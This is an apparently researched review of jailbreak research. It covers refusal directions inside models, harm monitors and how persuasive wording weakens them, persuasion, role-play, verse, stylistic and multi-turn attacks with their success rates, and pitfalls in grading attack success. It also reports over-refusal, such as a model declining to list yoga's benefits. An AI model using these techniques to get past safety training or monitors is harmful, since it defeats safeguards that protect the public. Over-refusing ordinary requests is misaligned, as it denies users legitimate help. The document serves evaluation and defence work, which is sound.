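Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. At each token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a consistent difference between the lists for two kinds of text as a direction in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activity that harmful and harmless instructions produced in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in this activity that controlled refusal. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the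 models answer harmful requests that they normally refused.

They also examined what happened to this signal during a jailbreak. When they added a computer-generated string to harmful requests in a small Qwen model, the refusal signal dropped to about the level of a harmless request. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the computer-generated string present, they drew on that string. This account is fairly detailed, but it covers only one gibberish string in one model, and a persuasive story may work differently.

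Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used a different search method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* and found several directions that each control refusal, including some that work independently of one another. They also found whole regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the original result was based on English.

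*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. The kinds had clearly different directions, but strengthening any one of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. The experiment did not test training, but if refusal training works similarly, this may help explain why vendors struggle to make a model stricter without over-refusal.

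### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their refusal direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two are distinct. They examined models' internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the reply, after the role markers. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled harmless requests that the model answered.

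To check that the signals had different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) also found that the two signals diverge in some layers, or stages of processing, and confirmed the pattern in five families of models.

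This suggests that a reworded request could succeed either by looking harmless to the model or by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work the second way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something comparable within answers. The harm signal in the model's internal activity grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although researchers see this mainly when they insert the role marker that normally opens a reply.

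If the harm signal remained after most rewordings, a vendor could use it to detect reworded harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor based on this idea. On persuasive rewordings that had jailbroken a Qwen model, the monitor was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a separate safeguard classifier.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the work on 15 open models, with much less encouraging results. They too found separate signals for harm and refusal. But on reworded requests, a simple classifier based on the words in a request ranked requests by harm better than the original monitor did in every model. Under persuasive wording, the harm signal detected fewer harmful requests than the model refused.

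The two studies' results may differ partly because of false alarms. Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests of every kind. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, and they included harmless requests worded in alarming language. This makes their comparison fairer, and it suggests that persuasive wording often weakens the harm signal as well as the refusal.

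The signal just before the reply did better, catching 44 percent of harmful requests, while the model was counted as refusing 32 percent. But the signal largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. Part of its advantage came from replies that declined in unusual words. The software recognised refusals by stock phrases, so it had counted these replies as answers.

Such signals may also reflect vocabulary more than meaning. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that different kinds of harm do not share a single direction, and that a direction can appear accurate because it picks up superficial features of the wording. Rewording a request changes those features.

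### From open models to a deployed chatbot

Almost all the work on models' internal activity uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot examine this activity in GPT or Claude. Most of the models studied are small, and some are several years old. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or the leading commercial ones.

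A product also surrounds its model with other text and software. Mishra and colleagues ran every model without a system prompt, as many laboratory tests do, but a system prompt can greatly change the results. After Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal inside Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 80 percent of test requests without its default system prompt and 23 percent with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference. A deployer cannot tell from these results how its own prompt would perform.

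Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence about causes than experiments that only observe it. But strengthening a direction in that activity until the model refuses shows only that the direction can produce refusals, and ordinary refusals may arise in another way. Joad and colleagues therefore describe their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and do not claim that refusal depends on it.

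None of their 11 categories covers refusals that a deployer requests in a system prompt. When they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A kitchenware chatbot that declines to write Python may therefore rely on partly different internal activity from one that declines to give a poison recipe.

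## Experiments that put the same request in different words

Researchers can also measure the effect of wording by sending a model two versions of the same request and comparing how often it answers each one. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, so they can test commercial models as well as open ones.

In most of these experiments, researchers take a fixed set of disallowed requests and send a plain version and a reworded version of each to several models. A grader, usually another language model, checks whether each reply gives the disallowed answer. The attack success rate is the share of replies that do. In *JailMeter*, for example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 requests, reworded each using 11 methods, and tried the resulting 660 prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

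Studies use such different graders and definitions of success that their success rates are hard to compare. The difference in success rate between plain and reworded requests within one study is more reliable, because the same grader judged both.

A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next. Some researchers try many requests once each, which shows how widely a rewording works. Others repeat a few requests thousands of times, which measures the effect on those requests precisely but shows little about others.

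### Ordinary persuasion

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, sorts the methods that make people more likely to agree to a request into seven principles. He was one of the researchers who tested all seven on GPT-4o mini in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). One of their two mild requests asked the model to call the user a jerk, and the other asked how to synthesise lidocaine, a widely used local anaesthetic.

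For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, but only one used the principle. In the authority pair, the user says that somebody has vouched for the request, either a famous AI developer or, in the control version, someone who knows nothing about AI. The researchers ran each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. A language model graded the replies yes or no, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

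On average, the model complied in 33.3 percent of the control conversations and 72.0 percent of those that used a principle.

| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Insult: control | Insult: persuasive | Lidocaine: control | Lidocaine: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's endorsement | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | A milder request first | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
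| Liking | Praise for the model | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | A bigger favour beforehand | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | A short time limit | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | A claim that most other models complied | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | A feeling of kinship | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was praise on the lidocaine request, where the control rate was already 99.9 percent.

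That control rate is odd because a prompt that the researchers had meant to be neutral made about as much difference as the strongest principle did. In the control for liking, the user complimented humanity in general before asking how to make lidocaine, and the model almost always explained. In the control for commitment, the user simply asked, and the model explained in 0.7 percent of conversations.

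With 1,000 conversations on each side of a pair, chance cannot explain most of the gaps, so the change in wording must have caused them. It is less clear that the psychological principle was responsible, because each principle had only one pair of wordings per request and this model was so sensitive to any change in wording. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

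The control for commitment was also less closely matched than the others. It had no earlier exchange, while the persuasive version began with a related question and a full answer. Any earlier chemistry answer might have had the same effect, just as the kitchenware chatbot's ounce converter became an example for its next reply.

Meincke and colleagues then tried three more insults and two more compounds. In this larger set of 70,000 conversations, the average effect fell from 39 to 28 percentage points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied by request.

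### Persuasion on newer models

In a pilot with GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family, persuasion had a much smaller effect. The researchers tested 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of them GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt, and in another 10 it never complied with either version. In the other 27, which covered 54,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 percent.

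Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues now label their 2025 work preliminary. Its replacement, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The researchers used more serious requests, for instructions on synthesising six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opiate and a stimulant. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3 percent with the control wording to 51.3 percent with the persuasive wording. It rose for every persuasion principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

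The baseline of 35.3 percent depends partly on how the researchers chose the substances. They ran a pilot and kept only substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, which avoided the problem they had met with GPT-4o. The baseline therefore does not measure how often these models generally give out drug recipes. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the rates also count partial answers, such as those that name the chemicals but leave out temperatures and amounts.

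Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47 to 83 percent. Unity raised it from 23 to 45 percent and social proof from 57 to 76 percent. The other four principles each added between 7 and 10 percentage points.

These gains are measured against a matched control, so they may be a poor guide to what a user gains over simply asking. In the published example, the control for commitment is again the bare question, and the models complied with it 47 percent of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, at rates between 26 and 45 percent. If the example is typical, a user who tried one of those four would have done better to ask directly, slightly or by a wide margin depending on the technique.

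The drop in the effect from 39 points to 16 is also hard to interpret, because the models, requests, prompts and grading all changed. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". The researchers therefore made the tactics less obvious, for example by burying a deadline in a long list of dull details. The 16-point figure measures persuasion by people who had studied how these models resist it, and flattery from an amateur could easily make a model less likely to comply.

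All three models are among their vendors' smaller and cheaper models, and every prompt was in English. The experiment supports the claim that social cues can influence models even when they reason, but it does not show how far this applies to the largest models.

### Assumed roles and claims of authority

In role play, a user asks the model to speak as a character who would normally give the disallowed answer. This was among the best-known methods in 2023, though Claude v1.3 already refused every role-play request in Wei and colleagues' tests.

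The 2026 persuasion experiment offers an indirect measure for newer models, because several of its published control prompts cast the model as a student in a short scene. The models complied 23 percent of the time when a stranger in the scene asked the question, about half the rate for the bare question. Each figure comes from 9,000 conversations with the same three models about the same six substances. The comparison suggests that the role made the models more cautious, although the prompts also differed in other ways. When a relative asked instead, compliance rose to 45 percent, about the same as for the bare question.

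A user can also claim to be a doctor, a researcher or a manager who has already approved the request. The request might be legitimate if the claim is true, but a chatbot usually cannot check whether it is.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that can make payments, counts transfers that the agent had no permission to make. At three of its levels, the model itself was the only safeguard. At those levels, single messages that claimed authority produced 5 such transfers in 18,885 attempts, while direct requests produced 1 in 13,188 attempts. Claims of authority may have helped slightly, but they failed more than 99.9 percent of the time.

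An expert's endorsement raised GPT-4o mini's compliance on lidocaine by 90 percentage points, while a comparable appeal to authority raised the newer models' compliance on regulated drugs by 10. The payment results are lower still, perhaps because vendors train models to be more careful about moving money than about explaining chemistry. The deployer's instructions can matter far more than the user's claims. When the prompt at another level of the benchmark instructed the model to call the payment tool, the agent made the transfer at the first message in 51.6 percent of 3,408 conversations.

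### Fiction and verse

A story or poem can present a disallowed request as a literary exercise, often with metaphors in place of words common in requests that models refuse. The largest test of verse is by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each into a poem with the same aim. They sent both versions once to each of 25 models from nine companies, which produced about 60,000 replies. A majority vote of three models decided whether each reply was unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the three, although a model that had not written the poems would have been a more independent grader.

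On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 8 percent of the prose requests and 43 percent of the poems, but the rates varied widely between companies.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 2.3 percent of the prose requests and only 0.6 percent of the poems. But 20 poems the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62 percent of the time across the 25 models, so the results for automatically converted poems may understate what a skilled writer could do.

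Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted requests written in verse better than larger ones. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe replies to 1.5 percent of the poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7 percent and GPT-5 to 6.1 percent. The researchers suggest that a small model may fail to recognise the request in a poem. The pattern is not general, since Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model gave unsafe replies to 69 percent of the poems, compared with 55 percent for the company's flagship. The experiment cannot separate the effects of metaphor, metre and storytelling.

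### Unusual formats and languages

A request in an unfamiliar form may get past refusal training, as Wei and colleagues' encoded requests sometimes did with GPT-4.

Some of the researchers who tested verse later tried other styles. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five ways and sent them to 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent when they were rewritten as a rambling memoir and 64.7 percent in archaic theological language. The rate for bureaucratic jargon fell between these two. Rates were high even for the most dangerous subjects, reaching 57 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

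Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, at 16.7 percent. OpenAI's had a rate of about 42 percent, although its models had resisted verse almost as well as Anthropic's. The two studies used different sets of models, but the contrast suggests that resistance to one unusual style may not carry over to another.

Galisai and colleagues interpret the results as a lack of "stylistic robustness". But besides changing the style, each prompt gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting or translating the text, that would reveal the disallowed information if completed. This task may have contributed as much to the high rates as the strange prose did, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

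Format alone may have little effect on compliance. In the 2026 persuasion experiment, the control for scarcity put the question in a data format that programs use to exchange information. The models complied 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the bare question.

There is less evidence about human languages. Bisconti and colleagues tested verse only in English and Italian, and say its effect in other languages is unknown. A model that reads a language poorly will also give worse answers in it, even if it has had little refusal training in that language.

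### Gradual escalation

A user can also spread a request over a conversation, starting with harmless questions and moving towards the disallowed one. Wolf and colleagues' mixture proof predicts that this can work, because each turn may shift the model a little further towards the behaviour the user wants.

Suppose the visitor to the kitchenware shop asks how many grams there are in an ounce, then how to convert any weight. They then ask the chatbot to set out the method in steps, and finally to put those steps in a form their computer can run. A filter that checks each message alone has nothing to block, because the last message does not mention Python and "those steps" is unclear without the earlier messages.

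The model, however, reads the whole conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write its reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t is the user's new message and H_{t−1} is everything said before it. A filter on single messages receives q_t without H_{t−1}, so it judges a different text from the one the model answers. A filter that reads the whole conversation could detect the drift, and one that reads replies could still catch the program at the end. This makes escalation easier to trace than the method Glukhov and colleagues studied, in which the user asks for the parts in separate conversations.

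The evidence that conversations work better than single messages is mixed. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) reports that people succeeded on more than 70 percent of requests against defences where the reported success rates for automated single messages had been in single digits. Scale Labs, which published the results, used 240 requests and compared the human attempts with six automated methods. Because the human attempts also ran over several turns, the comparison cannot show whether human authorship or the extra turns mattered more.

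*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns, because it tests the same harmful aims in single messages and in conversations. Messages that looked harmless alone succeeded as parts of a conversation, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased. The benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which may bias the comparison in favour of conversations.

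In the payment benchmark *APort Vault*, conversations led to more unauthorised transfers than single messages did, but almost all of the increase came from one technique, forging receipts in a data format. Messages containing these receipts caused 1 unauthorised transfer in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 in 2,183 conversations. The other five categories together caused 9 in 34,453 single-message attempts and 18 in 32,730 conversations. An average over all six categories would have suggested that conversation helps attackers generally.

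The measured success rate also depends on how long researchers keep trying and how strictly they grade the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared five escalation methods on 159 harmful requests. With the methods' original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, one method succeeded on 81 percent of requests to GPT-5. Its success rate fell to 46 percent with a limit of 10 exchanges and no restarts, and to 11 percent when three different graders also had to agree that the answer was harmful.

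Under these stricter conditions, the five methods succeeded for between 8 and 25 percent of requests on GPT-5, and between 18 and 67 percent on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was harder to manipulate, but a user who could send ten messages still had a fair chance of getting a disallowed answer. The two most successful methods adapted each message to the model's last reply, as a person would, instead of following a script.

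### What the design leaves out

In all these experiments the researchers choose the requests. A benchmark that gives 12 kinds of harm equal space does not reflect what people ask for, and one that selects borderline requests leaves more room for persuasion to change the answer. Most of the tests also reach the model through the vendor's programming interface, without a deployer's system prompt and filters. Bisconti and colleagues note that these could either reduce or increase the effect of verse.

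Researchers are also unusually patient and rarely have to worry about losing their accounts. Suppose a rewording works 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, but the chance falls to 23 percent if the vendor suspends the account after five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request several times will probably refuse it again, so persistence may help less than this. But a user can also stop after the first success, while a researcher's average includes every failure.

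## How experiments count success

An attack success rate depends on which requests researchers send, how many times they try each one, how they grade the answers, and how much an answer must contain to count as harmful. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even for the same model.

For n requests with up to k attempts at each, the usual calculation is

ASR = (requests with at least one answer that the grader calls harmful) / n

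Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this attack success rate, despite its name, is the share of requests that succeed at least once, not the share of attacks that succeed. Some researchers instead average over all attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives both formulas. If ten requests are each tried ten times and each produces one harmful answer, the average is 10 percent and the share of requests is 100 percent.

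### Requests that nobody forbids

One comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break vendors' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 percent of these requests succeeded without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The comparison had reported success rates above 80 percent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been answers to ordinary questions.

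Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found other faults. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests, 24 are for bomb-making instructions. Another set includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that leading models refused and whose answers could be checked. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour.

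### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent in 100 attempts and 98 percent in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that reported 89 percent success for a method that varies how the model chooses each token, and 31 percent for one that adds a computer-generated string. For the first method, 392 answers were generated for each request and only the most harmful-looking one was graded. The second method was graded on a single answer per request, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

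Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B the 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with more randomness in its word choice. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 percent on the same model, and most had scored below 60 percent. The graders differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate methods work little better than asking repeatedly.

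The formula is easy to misuse because p is the chance of success for one particular request, while published rates are averages over many requests. Suppose the average is 1 percent. If every request has a 1 percent chance on each attempt, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once for about 63 percent of requests. But if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the rate stays at 1 percent however many times anyone tries. Real requests fall somewhere between these extremes, so putting an average into the formula overstates how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts.

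The formula also assumes independent attempts, which a researcher gets by starting a fresh conversation with the same wording each time. That assumption fails when a user keeps arguing in one conversation, where they can also learn from each reply.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the effect of repeating a request. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, at a common default level of randomness. None of the requests had succeeded in their main test, which used one answer per request. After 100 attempts, 50 percent of the requests had succeeded at least once according to the strictest of three graders, and about 42 percent according to an informal check by hand.

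Even this result is not enough to work out the chance of success per attempt. About 50 percent of requests would succeed within 100 attempts if every request had a chance of about 0.7 percent per attempt, or if half had a chance of 5 percent and the rest had none. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be 99.9 percent in the first case and still 50 percent in the second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

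They also showed that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, another small open model, a method based on nested fiction succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one answer per request, while an automated rewriting method succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers per request, the fiction method succeeded on 66 percent and the rewriting method on 16 percent. The five-answer limit also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

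### What counts as an answer

The simplest grader searches each reply for phrases from a list of refusals and counts any reply without one as a success. If somebody asks the kitchenware chatbot for a Python program and it replies with a paragraph about snakes, this grader records a success. It may also record a refusal when the chatbot says "I'm sorry for the delay" and then writes the program.

Souly and colleagues showed in 2024 how many reported successes were of the first kind. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43 percent of the time, and it printed the beginning of what appeared to be bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the full answers, they found nothing anyone could act on.

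They then hired five people to rate answers from 0 to 1, which produced 1,361 rated answers covering 17 jailbreak methods. The list of refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did, on average. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge three things and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague and implausible answer scores zero, as a refusal does. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings. With this grader, only six of 37 jailbreak methods averaged above 0.3 on GPT-4o. But picking the best method for each request would have given an average of 0.95, so the model was still easy to jailbreak for anyone willing to try every method.

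Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem with translation two years later. They tested eight methods on three small open models, with 150 combinations of request and model per method. For translation into less common languages, checking replies against a list of refusal phrases gave 144 successes, a trained classifier gave 94, and a Qwen model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 4. They read Vicuna's 50 selected replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. For the fiction method, however, the classifier counted no successes and the Qwen model counted 56.

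Researchers who score answers still have to choose a threshold for success. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5. An answer rated three out of five for both specificity and persuasiveness scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either rating makes it a success. Definitions of success differ even when people do the grading. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong, while Huang and colleagues required a complete answer for their JailMeter framework.

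### The same answers under different graders

Huang and colleagues published JailMeter in July 2026. They sent 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, kept 330 answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, and labelled 73 of them as successes. They then ran their own grader and several existing ones on the 330 answers. Their published error rates imply that the graders counted very different shares of these answers as successes.

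| Grader | Answers counted as successes | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – |
| JailbreakRadar, which accepts partial or indirect help | 92% | 29% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35% | 80% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 81% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 0% | 78% |

The grader in the last row labelled every answer a failure and still matched the human labels 78 percent of the time, because 78 percent of the answers were failures. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a grader.

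JailMeter tries to remove whatever the jailbreak has added to the answer, such as a story, before judging it. One model splits the answer into short pieces, and another selects those that bear on the original request. Two more rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the process repeats until the combined rating stops improving. A final model then judges whether the selected pieces reflect the intent of the request and answer it fully. Huang and colleagues adopt this definition of success, arguing that the disagreement between graders shows the need for an intuitive and accurate one. The final model agreed with the human labels 88 percent of the time when given the whole answer, and 97 percent when given the selected pieces. Several older jailbreak methods scored far below their original published rates under JailMeter, often because the target model had answered a question that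 had drifted from the harmful one.

JailMeter's 97 percent is based on labels that its developers wrote using the definition it was built to apply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) is a more neutral comparison of six graders on the same 330 answers and on 400 others that people had labelled. Five of the graders need a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one.

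StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 93 percent of the 330 answers, compared with 81 percent in Huang and colleagues' test. Much of the difference is probably because Mu ran it on a newer Qwen model with its refusals removed, while Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. A paper that names StrongREJECT but not the model running it therefore omits something that probably affects the grader's accuracy. JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, performed best, agreeing with people on 95 percent of the 330 answers and 92 percent of the 400. Mu ranked StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier next, ahead of JailMeter.

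Mu favours graders that divide the decision into parts, and advises testing them on more than one dataset and checking how often they mistake failures for successes. JADES misclassified 4 to 6 percent of failures as successes. JADES's developers had compiled the 400 answers, though, and all the material was in English.

### How grading errors distort comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a grader's mistakes. If the true success rate is t, and the grader catches a share c of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, the reported rate will on average be

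c × t + f × (1 − t)

A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make one appear safer. Suppose attacks succeed 50 percent of the time against both models. On the first model's answers, the grader catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. On the second model's answers, it catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The grader is right 80 percent of the time on both. When attacks succeed only 1 percent of the time, a grader that wrongly flags 5 percent of failures will produce a measured rate of about 6 percent, and most of the successes it counts will be mistakes.

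False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one if it grades a hundred of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this on four open models, using several methods, one of which makes up to 10,000 small random changes to each request. A StrongREJECT classifier flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. In one comparison, the random-change method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

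Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. One grader had already flagged every answer in the selection, which removed the easy refusals and left the misleading answers, so this test was much harder than Mu's. Still, the graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict, so a majority vote, like the one Bisconti and colleagues used for their poems, is less reliable than it seems. The researchers advise collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

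Graders can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human votes on 596 answers. A trained classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, but three general chat models caught only 6 to 65 percent. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57 to 100 percent of cases. A jailbreak that makes a model add a disclaimer to its answer could therefore look weaker than it is. The paper recommends that researchers publish their grader's error rates on a human-labelled sample.

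*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that success rates can depend more on the grader than on the attack. It proposes replacing the grader's single verdict with several simpler tasks. This method is designed to avoid counting false successes, even though it misses some real ones as a result.

### Whether a jailbroken model answers less well

A poor answer may mean the jailbreak itself has made the model worse at the task. To test this, Souly and colleagues tried their 37 methods on a model whose developers had removed its refusals, and on harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

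Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It is hard to check whether a weapon recipe would work, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made the models refuse those. They did this with a system prompt, with extra training, or by rewording maths problems to be about bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax:

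tax = (usual accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / usual accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered counted towards its accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 percent of a set of school maths problems. When another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt to jailbreak it, its accuracy fell by about nine-tenths, to roughly 8 percent. Filling the prompt with examples of the model answering such questions reduced its accuracy very little. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy on the problems about bombs. Methods with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and larger Llama models did not generally lose less than smaller ones.

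In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, disputed that last finding. In their tests, Haiku 4.5 lost about four times as much of its usual score as Opus 4.6. They advise vendors not to rely on any such loss when arguing that a model is safe.

The choice of jailbreaks explains much of the disagreement. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from methods in which another model rewrites the prompt, and that model can obscure or change the question even when instructed not to. Zhu and colleagues instead used only jailbreaks that wrap or encode the question by a fixed rule, most of which came from people who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards. Most were ciphers, and the more capable models lost less partly because they could decode more of them. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

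Neither study measured how useful a jailbroken model is to a criminal. Zhu and colleagues used harmless multiple-choice biology questions, which the models had little reason to refuse. Most of the jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The loss in performance was larger on harder work. Across all the models, it averaged 12 percent on the test that relied most on recall and 22 percent on the one that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary trial in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the loss averaged 40 percent. Yet one automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the multiple-choice questions by only 2 percent.

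Both studies indicate that a jailbreak may reduce the quality of a model's answers only slightly if it leaves the question intact. They differ on whether the reduction is smaller for more capable models. On that question, the newer study is the better guide to current products, although it covers only one vendor. An attack counted as successful on a 2026 model is probably more likely to have produced a usable answer than one counted as successful on a 2023 model, at least for questions that mainly require knowledge.

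### What to ask of a published percentage

- Did the vendor or deployer really forbid these requests, and how often did the model answer the plain versions?
- Is the figure a share of requests or of attempts, and how many attempts did each request get?
- Did the plain requests get as many attempts as the reworded ones?
- Did a success require a complete answer, some relevant information, or only the absence of a refusal?
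- Which model did the grading, and how often did people disagree with it on answers from this chatbot and this method?
- Did anyone check whether the answers were correct?

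## Defences, and how they fare when attackers adapt

A low attack success rate may mean that a defence works, or only that the attacks are older than the defence. Researchers often use static tests, in which they try a fixed collection of jailbreaks against a defence. These tests take little effort, and anyone can repeat them. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence and can change their approach whenever it stops them.

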